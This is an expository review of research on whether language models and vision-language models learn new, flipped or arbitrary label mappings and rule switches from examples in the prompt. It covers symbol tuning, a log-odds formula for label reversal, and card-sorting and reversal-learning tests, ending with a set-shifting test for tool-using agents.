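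Fixed features hurt performance when the test pictures are very different from the training pictures. *BOIL* (2020) describes a variant of MAML whose last feature layer does change during adaptation. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that this variant does better than both MAML and the head-only version when training and test pictures come from different datasets. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that the same weakness explains MAML's result on their random transformations, where its learned starting weights did worse on MNIST than ordinary gradient descent did.

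### Categories and structures that are new

Learning new categories takes much more evidence than learning the names of familiar ones. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (Proroković, 2026) tested this with a neural cellular automaton, a grid of identical small units that exchange information with their neighbours. Each unit has a memory, which it updates whenever the automaton receives the correct label for a picture. The weights stay fixed after training, so the automaton can store what it learns about a new task only in these memories.

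In each task, the automaton had to tell apart five related classes of small photographs, such as five kinds of fish. It trained on 12 such groups, and the final test used four others: aquatic mammals, insects, medium-sized mammals and people. The tasks do not strictly contradict each other, because each group has its own pictures. But the test classes were new and their numbering from 1 to 5 was arbitrary, so the automaton could not do better than chance without evidence.

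With an empty memory, the automaton got 20.0% right, exactly chance. After one pass through 2,500 labelled pictures from the new group, it got 48.2%. A similar network without the memory, trained from scratch on each group, reached 54.4%. The automaton made up 82% of the difference between chance and full training, although it processed each picture only once and the comparison network processed them dozens of times.

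Those 2,500 labels could carry up to about 5,800 bits, while a permutation of five names carries only 6.9 bits. Even so, neither network came close to a perfect score. Most of the difficulty was in telling the classes apart. On people, where the classes were baby, boy, girl, man and woman, even training from scratch reached only 36.2%.

However, the automaton's result still depends partly on reused features, because the layers that turn pictures into features kept their weights from the original 12 groups. The comparison network could retrain those layers for each new group. The automaton's memory was also fragile. After the second pass through the same pictures, further passes helped little or not at all, and in one version accuracy had fallen to 29.4% by the twentieth.

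A model may also have to learn how things relate to each other. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a hidden grid or line. For the grids, the model read a long sequence of words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring positions. For the lines, it read pairs of neighbouring words. The positions changed each session, so the same word could have different neighbours, and the model could not work them out from what was stored in its weights.

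Four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2, picked up the structure. Their internal representations of neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between representations roughly matched distances on the grid. The models could also continue the sequence with a valid neighbour. But when the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to reply in a new turn, accuracy fell sharply, even though the representations matched the grid just as well.

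In a harder test, the models had to use the map for something else. After the sequence, they saw several pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models reached about 40% at best. Picking one of the other 15 words at random would score about 7%, so the models had learned something. But when the rule was a single step, a model would score 33% by naming any word it had seen next to the given one.

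When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some open models scored above 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Longer sequences and worked examples of the whole task didn't help, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the models had formed the map but could not use it reliably.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better than the open models when the words were on a line, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes once they had the coordinates. Without the coordinates, they usually recognised that the sequence came from a grid of the right size, but a model can describe the grid's shape correctly without knowing where any particular word belongs.

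## Can language models follow mappings that contradict their pretraining?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text and stores mappings in its weights that it brings to every test. For example, it learns from text about films that glowing reviews are called positive and scathing ones negative. A prompt that labels glowing reviews "negative" contradicts this mapping, so the benchmark designer has to write only one of the two contradictory tasks.

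This makes contradictory tasks easy to build, since almost any familiar classification task will do, but it gives the designer less control. With shuffled labels or the STAGGER rules, a designer can make all the mappings equally likely, but pretraining makes the usual meaning of "negative" far more likely than its opposite, by an unknown amount.

The less likely a reversed mapping is at the outset, the more evidence even a good learner needs to accept it. If the usual mapping and its reverse were equally likely and labels were reliable, one labelled review would show which applied. Suppose instead that the odds against a reversal are a million to one, and that one label in ten is wrong whichever mapping applies. Each reversed label is then nine times as likely under the reversed mapping as under the usual one, so an ideal reasoner needs seven of them before it favours the reversal. A model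 that still gives the usual answer after three or four reversed examples may therefore be learning correctly from a strong initial expectation that the usual mapping applies.

### Flipped labels and arbitrary labels

Researchers use two tests to separate what a model expects from what it can learn. *Flipped labels* swap the usual names, so pretraining favors the wrong answer. *Arbitrary labels* replace them with names unrelated to the task, such as "blorp", so pretraining doesn't favor any answer. Both tests can use the same prompt, which contains two labelled reviews and asks for the label of a third.

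| Text in the prompt | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An amazing film" | positive | negative | blorp |
| "A waste of time" | negative | positive | dax |
| "I loved every minute" | ? | ? | ? |

With the usual labels, "positive" is the correct answer for a positive input, but it is weak evidence of learning because a model could give it without reading the examples. With flipped labels, a model that follows the examples answers "negative", while one that relies on pretraining answers "positive". With arbitrary labels, a model that follows the examples answers "blorp", and one that ignores them will be right about half the time.

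Over many questions, the two scores are most informative together.

| Answers that follow flipped labels | Answers that follow arbitrary labels | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| near 0% | near 50% | The model ignores the labels in the examples |
| near 0% | near 100% | It can learn new names, but the usual meaning wins a conflict |
| near 50% | near 50% | The examples unsettle the usual mapping without replacing it |
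| near 100% | near 100% | It follows whatever mapping the examples show |

If the prompt specifies that the task is about sentiment, both tests require only relabelling. Without that instruction, the model must also work out that the labels depend on sentiment rather than, say, review length.

Some papers score the flipped test against the original answer key, so a model that follows the examples gets very low accuracy, while others flip the key too. To keep the results comparable, the figures below give the share of answers that follow the examples wherever the published numbers allow it.

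### The first results, from 2023

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) tested models from OpenAI and Google on two-label tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, with 16 examples per label. With correct labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (2022) got 90.3% of answers right. When all the labels in the examples were flipped, it gave the usual answer 22.5% of the time, so about 77% of its answers followed the examples. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 9.7%, so the model went about 84% of the way to a complete reversal.

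With flipped labels, the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, fell to chance but not below it. Smaller models barely changed their answers. The researchers concluded that the ability to override pretraining appears only at large scale. The clearest evidence comes from Google's PaLM, because its three sizes had the same training data. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models, and their training could also have differed.

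Large models also did better when the labels were arbitrary words ("foo" and "bar"). With eight examples per label, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80% on detecting hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while two weaker models in the same family scored around chance.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects on the two tests. It raised the smallest PaLM model's score with arbitrary labels by 9.6 percentage points. But with flipped labels, the instruction-tuned PaLM models did no better than chance, whereas ordinary PaLM models followed the examples in up to 69% of answers. Instruction tuning teaches a model both to use examples and to rely on the usual meanings of the words in a task, and the two conflict when the labels are flipped.

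#### Training on arbitrary names

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to make instruction-tuned PaLM models rely more on the examples in the prompt and less on what they had learned in pretraining. They trained the models further on 22 datasets whose labels they had replaced with random numbers, words and strings of letters from a set of about 30,000. They also removed the instructions, so a model could work out the task only from the examples. Shuffling labels between tasks had stopped memorisation in MAML for much the same reason.

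The table shows average accuracy on eleven new datasets, with new arbitrary labels and four examples per label. Guessing gives 42.4%.

| Model size | With an instruction, before and after | Without an instruction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The gap between the columns shows how much harder it is for a model to work out what to classify than to learn new names for the categories. After symbol tuning, the largest model scored 80.0% when it was given an instruction describing the task and had to learn only the label names from the examples. It scored 63.6% when it had to learn both from the examples. Symbol tuning also helped the smallest model on these tasks, but lowered its accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions from 63.9% to 57.6%.

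Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, yet it increased the share of answers that followed them by 26.5 to 34.0 percentage points. This raised the average only to about chance, although the models did much better than chance on some datasets. A model that treated every label as an arbitrary name should find flipped labels no harder than a made-up label such as "blorp", so the labels' usual meanings probably still influenced the answers. But the datasets were also hard. Even with arbitrary labels and no instruction, the models scored only 10 to 21 points above chance, which limits how well they could be expected to do with flipped labels.

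#### Does the usual meaning ever wear off?

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth studied how a model's answers change as the prompt includes more examples. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at every number of examples that fit in the prompt. They measured the probability the models gave each label as well as the accuracy of the top answer.

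With flipped labels, the models followed the examples more often than chance. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models remained less certain than with the usual labels, and their certainty levelled off before the prompt was full. A warning that the labels were flipped helped early on but made no difference later. The researchers conclude that the examples could not fully overcome what the models had learned in pretraining.

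The gap in certainty was not reliably smaller in larger models. Certainty was measured by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely over the labels. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the difference in entropy fell from 0.52 to 0.17 on film reviews but rose from 0.75 to 1.00 on news topics.

The models learned the arbitrary labels "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse, as one would expect if pretraining had not made either mapping more likely. They learned both versions more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the flipped ones, so the difficulty with flipped labels was not only due to having to learn label names from a prompt.

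Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify which of two researchers had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. All but one of the models beat chance. This task requires more than learning new names for familiar categories, because a model's weights contain no information about how these two people write, though the model may well have learned which features of style tend to distinguish authors.

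### Small models and an impossible score

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models performed eight classification tasks, given one, two, four or eight examples with either correct or inverted labels. The study concludes that small models "cannot flip their labels", based mainly on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

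That rate could not have been anything else. The definition counts an answer only if it equals the true label *and* equals the inverted label:

$$P\big(\text{answer}=\text{true label}\ \text{and}\ \text{answer}=\text{inverted label}\big)$$

Inversion always changes the label, so no answer can match both the original label and the inverted one. For a positive review, the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". Every model therefore scores zero by definition, even one that follows the inverted labels perfectly, so the score is not evidence about what the models can do.

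On two-label tasks, any valid answer other than the true label is the inverted one, so the share of answers that follow the inversion is 100% minus the accuracy. The table gives this share for SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The last column is a control that shows how often each model gave the opposite of the true label when all eight examples were labeled correctly.

| Model | 1 inverted example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 correct examples |
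|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 15.8% |
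| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 9.3% |

With eight inverted examples, the base Llama model gave the opposite label in 62.6% of cases, compared with 8.1% when the examples were correct. This 54.5-point increase counts as adaptation because the examples caused it and it went in the direction they required, but the adaptation was incomplete, since a full reversal would have been about 84 points. For Gemma 3 4B, the rate of opposite labels hardly changed.

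All eight rows were still rising at eight examples, most of them steeply. Eight examples were too few for most of these models to reverse their answers most of the time, but the results don't show what the models would have done with thirty or a hundred.

The prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as "POS" or "NEG", which stayed the same when the labels in the examples were inverted. The instruction then conflicted with the examples, and a model that kept giving the usual answer was following the instruction. This may partly explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the inversion more often than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks.

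The tasks with more labels provide better evidence for Krishna Kumar's view. For news articles, the examples replaced each of four topic names with the next one in a cycle. After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the true topic 44% of the time, the shifted topic 21% of the time, and one of the other two topics in the remaining 35%. With correct examples, only 14% of its answers were wrong. The shifted examples therefore disrupted the model's use of the usual mapping without getting it to follow the new one consistently.

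Another claim, that correct examples mostly refine what a model would have answered anyway, held for film reviews but not for spotting duplicate questions. On film reviews, 86.4% of the instruction-tuned Llama's answers were both correct and the same as without examples. On duplicate questions, its accuracy rose from 40.6% without examples to 78.4% with eight, and only a third of its correct answers with eight examples matched its answers without them.

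#### Models that read with a limited memory

A *state-space model* has a memory of fixed size, like the recurrent networks described earlier, and some hybrid models combine this design with a transformer's. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They always replaced each correct label with a particular wrong one, in both the examples and the answer key, and gave the models 4 to 32 examples.

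All seven models scored higher with flipped examples than with no examples, and those that use attention gained the most as the number of examples grew. The state-space model Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 also improved with flipped examples, although they had gained almost nothing from correct ones. The researchers infer that all of these designs can learn an unfamiliar mapping from the prompt.

However, a gain in score can overstate how well a model follows the new mapping. Suppose a model answers 70% of two-label questions correctly under the usual labels. If the baseline is also scored with the flipped answer key, the model starts at 30%. Examples that only make it guess at random will raise its score to 50%, an apparent gain of 20 points. Only a score clearly above chance on the flipped key would show that the model had followed the new mapping.

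### How many examples does a reversal need?

The studies so far used 8, 32 or as many examples as would fit, and they disagree about whether models can follow flipped labels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that could account for much of the disagreement. It treats a prompt as evidence that gradually shifts the odds between two mappings:

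$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model's answer follows the flipped labels, and *N* is the number of examples. The constant *b* is the log odds before any examples, so it is strongly negative when pretraining opposes the flip. *γ* sets how strongly the examples affect the odds, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If *α* were zero, the hundredth example would count as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues included *α* because earlier work had found that language models gain less from each additional example.

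The model is as likely to follow the flipped labels as the usual ones when the right-hand side is zero. The number of examples needed to reach that point is

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

To illustrate the formula with invented values, let *b* = −6 (odds of about 400 to 1 against the flip), *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5.

| Examples | Answers that follow the flipped labels |
|---|---|
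| 0 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 64 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

Someone who tested this model with only eight examples would report that it can't flip its labels, even though it can with a hundred. A stronger expectation takes more examples to overcome. If *b* were −12, the halfway point would move from 36 examples to 144.

The researchers tried the formula on sentences from financial news, rotating the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" so that each took on another's meaning. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from 2024. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.96. The model eventually adopted the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt an unusual personality, the study's main subject.

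The high correlation doesn't mean that the formula can forecast the effect of a longer prompt. Besides adding examples, the researchers pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the flipped labels, which the formula represents as raising or lowering *b*. They fitted four parameters to the results and tested the formula on strengths of this push that they had left out of the fit. The fitting data included every number of examples, so the test only checked whether the formula could fill gaps in a mostly known pattern.

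The formula also implies that enough examples will overcome any expectation, whereas Kossen and colleagues' models seemed to reach a limit. The two results may be compatible if *α* is close to 1, because the odds would then improve so slowly that the curve would be hard to tell from a plateau within the length of a 2023 model's prompt. Testing the same models with much longer prompts could distinguish slow improvement from a real limit.

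### Training on the flipped task

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using the same examples: putting them in the prompt, training the model on them, and doing both by training on prompts that contain examples. One of its tests describes a walk and asks whether it ends where it began. In the flipped version, the model must answer "no" if the walk ends where it began and "yes" if it doesn't.

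Google's Gemma 2 27B, from 2024, did very poorly on the flipped version when it had the examples only in its prompt. Both kinds of training worked much better, and the combined method worked best. It had a similar advantage on 23 ordinary reasoning tasks, with 72.3% accuracy from 30 examples, compared with 64.6% for prompting and 62.6% for training alone.

With fewer than ten examples, training alone scored highest on the flipped walks. Bornschein and colleagues explain that a model trained on so few walks was close to guessing, which scores about 50%. The models with examples in their prompts worked out the walks correctly but then gave the usual answer, so they scored below 50%. Any flipped test that reports accuracy alone can mislead in this way, and running the usual version alongside it shows which models are guessing.

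Telling the model during both training and testing that all the answers were flipped helped both methods considerably. This instruction removes most of the need to infer the mapping, so the improved scores measure whether the model can apply a reversal it has been told about.

### Pictures, and examples that do harm

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that examples that agree with pretraining harm many models that read both pictures and text. All the tests above are built on the assumption that such examples are harmless. The study separates *robustness*, whether a model keeps its accuracy when the prompt contains correct examples with the usual names, from *learning*, whether its accuracy rises when the examples use arbitrary names.

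The three tasks, each with four classes, used photographs from CIFAR, pictures of clothing, and computer-drawn shapes of random colour, size and position. In the *standard* condition, the examples had their true class names. In the *remapped* condition, each class had an arbitrary name, so a model had to learn the names from the examples. A third condition shuffled the labels among the examples to check whether a model used the labels at all.

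The table shows the accuracy of eleven open models on the photographs with no examples and with the largest number of examples that Rostami reports for each model in the main comparison (4 to 16). Chance accuracy is 25%.

| Model | Standard names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
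| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 100% → 71% | 40% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 92% → 64% | 28% → 32% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 92% → 57% | 32% → 21% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM 500M | 60% → 40% | 28% → 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 84% → 25% | 16% → 16% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 84% → 24% | 28% → 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72% → 4% | 32% → 16% |

SmolVLM 2B shows why the two properties need separate tests. It kept most of its accuracy with standard names. A practitioner might therefore conclude that it handles examples well, but it learned almost nothing from the examples. Only the two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters learned the arbitrary names.

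Qwen2-VL 2B's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% with one example and to 38% with 64. Since most of the drop came from the first example, a full memory can't be the main cause. All the model's answers were well formed, and its errors came from naming the wrong class. By contrast, 90–98% of the two smallest models' answers no longer contained a valid label.

Rostami attributes the differences to how developers trained the models to follow prompts, but the study didn't vary the training method, so the evidence for this is indirect. Rostami also argues that size doesn't predict the differences. That seems right across families, since the largest model did very badly. But within each of the four families that appear in two sizes, the larger model lost less accuracy, so size looks more important than Rostami suggests.

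#### Commercial models

Four commercial models took the same tests with photographs: Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four learned arbitrary names, reaching between 50% and 89% with eight examples. Three were also robust, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 88% to 12% with a few correctly labelled examples before partly recovering. None of the open models both learned arbitrary names and showed such a drop.

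That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The scores with standard names come from one run per model on 24 to 40 pictures. A drop of 76 points is too large to be sampling error, but an unlucky choice of examples or a quirk in the prompt's format might explain it. The two Claude models date from autumn 2025 and are the newest in any of these studies. The flipped and arbitrary tests still need to be run under comparable conditions on the much stronger models of late 2026.

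#### A small repair

Rostami then tried to repair Qwen2-VL 2B by adding an *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights, and training only those weights for 150 steps on prompts with arbitrary names. Accuracy with 16 examples and arbitrary names rose from 39% to 91% when the adapter was in the early and middle layers and the part that passes visual information to the language model. An adapter of about the same size in the late layers did not help. Rostami concludes that the model fails at combining the pictures with their labels, not at producing the answer.

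The rise to 91% may not show that the model uses the examples, because the training may have allowed a static solution. Rostami describes the training target in two ways. In the formula, the adapter is trained to answer with the arbitrary name, and each class keeps the same arbitrary name throughout. The adapter could then memorise the four shape-name pairs and ignore the examples, as MAML did with characters that had fixed labels. In the detailed procedure, the adapter is trained to answer with the *true* name, while the examples use arbitrary ones. It could then name the picture without using the examples.

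Two further results make it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole effect. First, the early and late adapters performed about equally with two examples or fewer, and the gap was largest with 8 and 16 examples. A stored list of names would have helped just as much with no examples. Second, training on a single artificial task also improved the model's accuracy on other pictures. With arbitrary names and 16 examples, accuracy rose from chance to 71% on photographs and 60% on clothing. Knowing the names of four shapes doesn't help a model tell a cat from a lorry, so the adapter must have improved how the model uses examples.

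This transfer is better evidence than the 91% score, and a small change to the training would make the case stronger. For symbol tuning, Wei, Hou and colleagues drew labels from thousands of candidates, so their models could not store one fixed set. If each of Rostami's prompts used freshly chosen names and the model had to answer with them, no fixed solution could beat chance on average, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the examples.

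## Do models notice when the correct mapping changes midway?

Flipped labels contradict a mapping the model learned in pretraining. In a test with a mapping switch, the model learns the first mapping during the session, and then the correct answers change without warning. It can detect the change only because answers that used to be right are now wrong.

Psychologists have long tested whether people notice when a rule changes. The best-known test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg described in 1948. The player matches each new card to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says whether each match is right, but not which attribute counts. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the examiner changes the rule.

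Suppose the key cards show (1) one red triangle, (2) two green stars, (3) three yellow crosses and (4) four blue circles. Two players have been sorting successfully by colour, and the rule has just changed to shape.

| New card | Match by colour | Match by shape (correct) | Match by number | Careful player | Stuck player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two red crosses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong |
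| one yellow circle | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1, wrong | 3, wrong |
| three green triangles | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1, right | 2, wrong |

Even an ideal player gets the first card wrong after the rule changes. That error rules out colour and leaves two candidates, so the next guess is right half the time. An ideal player therefore makes at least one error, and 1.5 on average. The careful player above was unlucky and tried number before shape. The stuck player keeps sorting by colour after feedback has ruled it out, which is called a *perseverative error*.

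*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the best strategy as changing attribute after a wrong match and keeping it after a right one. The player also needs to remember which attributes have failed, because someone who changes at random after each error may return to one that already failed, and so averages two errors per rule change instead of 1.5. The inference is easy, since choosing among three rules takes less than two bits of information.

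Papers count perseverative errors differently. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, count every error that follows the previous rule, including the unavoidable first one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) counts only repeats of a wrong category after negative feedback. By the first definition, the stuck player in the table makes three perseverative errors and the careful player makes one. By the second, the stuck player makes two and the careful player makes none. A count above zero by the first definition may therefore show only that the rule changed.

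### Reversal learning

In reversal learning, the two mappings are exact opposites, so one error can reveal every new answer. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests this with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and earns $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The correct side changes for all four words at unannounced points.

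A player who learns each word separately has to get all four wrong before recovering, but one who has worked out that the words change together needs only one error. The next trial, when the player sees a word that has not yet appeared since the switch, therefore helps distinguish the two.

Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on that trial was significantly above chance. In those sessions, people got more than 90% of these trials right and language models about 80%. These figures are similar partly because the researchers selected the sessions by accuracy on this same trial, so the share of sessions that qualified is more informative. That share was higher for people than for any group of models. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than open ones, but the commercial result is based on only 27 sessions across four models.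 Larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models did better than smaller ones.

### Why two card-sorting studies disagreed

Hao and colleagues concluded that language models had reached human-level flexibility. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 cards each to match, and changed the rule after ten correct matches in a row. The models saw the cards as pictures or as text, and answered at once or reasoned in writing first. Each condition was run ten times. The table shows the average number of rules the models completed, compared with an average of 4.7 for thirty people.

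| Model | Pictures, answer only | Text, answer only | Pictures, reasoning first | Text, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 102 cards described in text. Their accuracy ranged from 27% to 44%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. If every card points to three different options, as in the example above, a static solution that always sorts by colour gets a third right. The models therefore scored close to the static ceiling, and one scored below it.

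The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both, models failed when they had to answer at once. De Langis and colleagues told the models to reply with only the number of an option. In Hao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o completed 0.3 rules when it answered at once and 4.6 when it reasoned in writing first. De Langis and colleagues excluded written reasoning because people take about a second per card, which makes sense for a comparison with quick human judgements. But their results don't show whether a model could follow the switches if it could reason in writing first.

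The prompts also differed. De Langis and colleagues write that their instructions include a statement that the rule will change, but only one of their three printed templates includes it. All three templates also contain a faulty example, which matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles and gives the rule as "count", although the cards match by shape. The colour example matches two red circles to one red circle, which fits shape equally well.

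Hao and colleagues' prompt was much more helpful. It named the three attributes and said that the rule would never combine them. Without that second detail, the number of rules completed fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini, from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o, and from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude.

The weaker results may not show a failure to switch. De Langis and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise the longer a rule stayed in force, which suggests the models had not learned the rules in the first place. They changed the rule after 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had found it, whereas Hao and colleagues changed it only after ten successes. Accuracy in the De Langis study also declined over the session in all six models, but there was no run without a switch for comparison.

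Perseverative error counts are misleading for the same reason. With pictures and no written reasoning, Gemini averaged only 1.7, compared with 6.8 in its best condition, because it almost never completed a first rule and so had few chances to keep applying an old one. Claude made 6.3 in its best condition, more than Gemini's 1.7, but up to five of those errors were unavoidable because it completed five rules.

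### Three or four candidate rules

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models that could reason before answering. The easy version of the test has the usual three candidate rules, and the hard version adds background colour as a fourth. Each rule comes up twice, and a model completes it by giving five correct answers in a row. The score for a rule is 5/*g*, where *g* is the number of answers the model took to complete it, or zero if the model didn't complete it. With three rules and no ambiguous cards, an ideal player needs six or seven answers after a switch and averages 0.77.

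Ambiguous cards match the same option on more than one attribute, which can make the rule easier or harder to identify. In one printed example, the new card shows two red triangles and the first option shows two green triangles, so they match by both number and shape. The model chose that option and was wrong, which ruled out number and shape and left only colour. If the choice had been right, the model would still not have known which of the two rules applied.

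Haznitrama and colleagues tested the hard version with no ambiguous cards, with only the first card after a switch ambiguous, or with all the later cards ambiguous. If the first card is ambiguous, even a careful player may need nine answers to complete a rule, which gives a score of 0.56.

The table shows average scores for some of the models and for 11 people who, like the models, could see all their earlier answers and feedback.

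| Player | Text, 3 rules | Text, 4 rules | Pictures, 3 rules | Pictures, 4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Haznitrama and colleagues highlight models that beat a "human worst case", the score a careful person would get with the unluckiest guesses (0.71 with three rules and 0.56 with four). Eight of the ten models beat it on the easy text version. Real people did much better than the worst case, and the best models roughly matched them on text but did not beat them.

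Two error rates help distinguish the ways models fail. The first is the share of turns on which a model returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out since the last switch. The second is the share of wrong answers after the model has got three in a row right under the current rule. GPT-5 scored zero on both with text. In the four-rule text version, GLM 4.5V also scored zero on the second and completed its first rule in about seven answers. But it showed genuine perseveration, returning to ruled-out rules 68% of the time and completing only three of eight rules. GLM 4.6V spent an average of 63 answers on its first rule in the same version, so much of its trouble began before the first switch.

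### Does it help to know the test?

Haznitrama and colleagues name the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in their prompt, list the possible attributes, and explain that an "incorrect" reply means the model has either made a mistake or met a new rule. A good score therefore shows that a model can follow a procedure spelled out in the prompt, which psychologists have also written about for decades. It is weaker evidence that the model would suspect a rule change if the prompt hadn't mentioned the possibility.

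A model that knows the test could even expect the rule to change after ten correct matches and drop the old rule on the eleventh card, before making any error. Hao and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation with a version about alien planetary systems, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replace shapes, colours and numbers. The models did about as well as before, so they didn't depend on the familiar cards. But this version still had three attributes and still changed the rule after ten correct answers, so knowledge of the test's structure could still have helped.

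Gemini's results suggest that familiarity with the test didn't help it much. Anyone familiar with the test knows that each rule uses a single attribute, yet Gemini completed almost half as many rules when the prompt no longer ruled out combinations of attributes. A more direct check would vary run lengths unpredictably and count how often a model changes its rule before making an error.

### Agents whose tools stop working

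Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, disguised the card-sorting problem as office work. The agents are language models running in a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and a record of earlier actions. On each turn, a user asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft an email about it. The agent has fifteen tools for looking up free times, in three groups of five. All take the same inputs and do the same job under different names, but only one group works at a time. Calls to the others return only a failure notice.

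Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye copies the session into three branches. A works again in the first, group C works for the first time in the second, and B keeps working in the third, the control. After turn 65, the two branches that had a switch split again in the same way, and these sessions end at turn 90. The tree has nine endpoints, three of them controls, and Ye ran it 16 times for each of four models.

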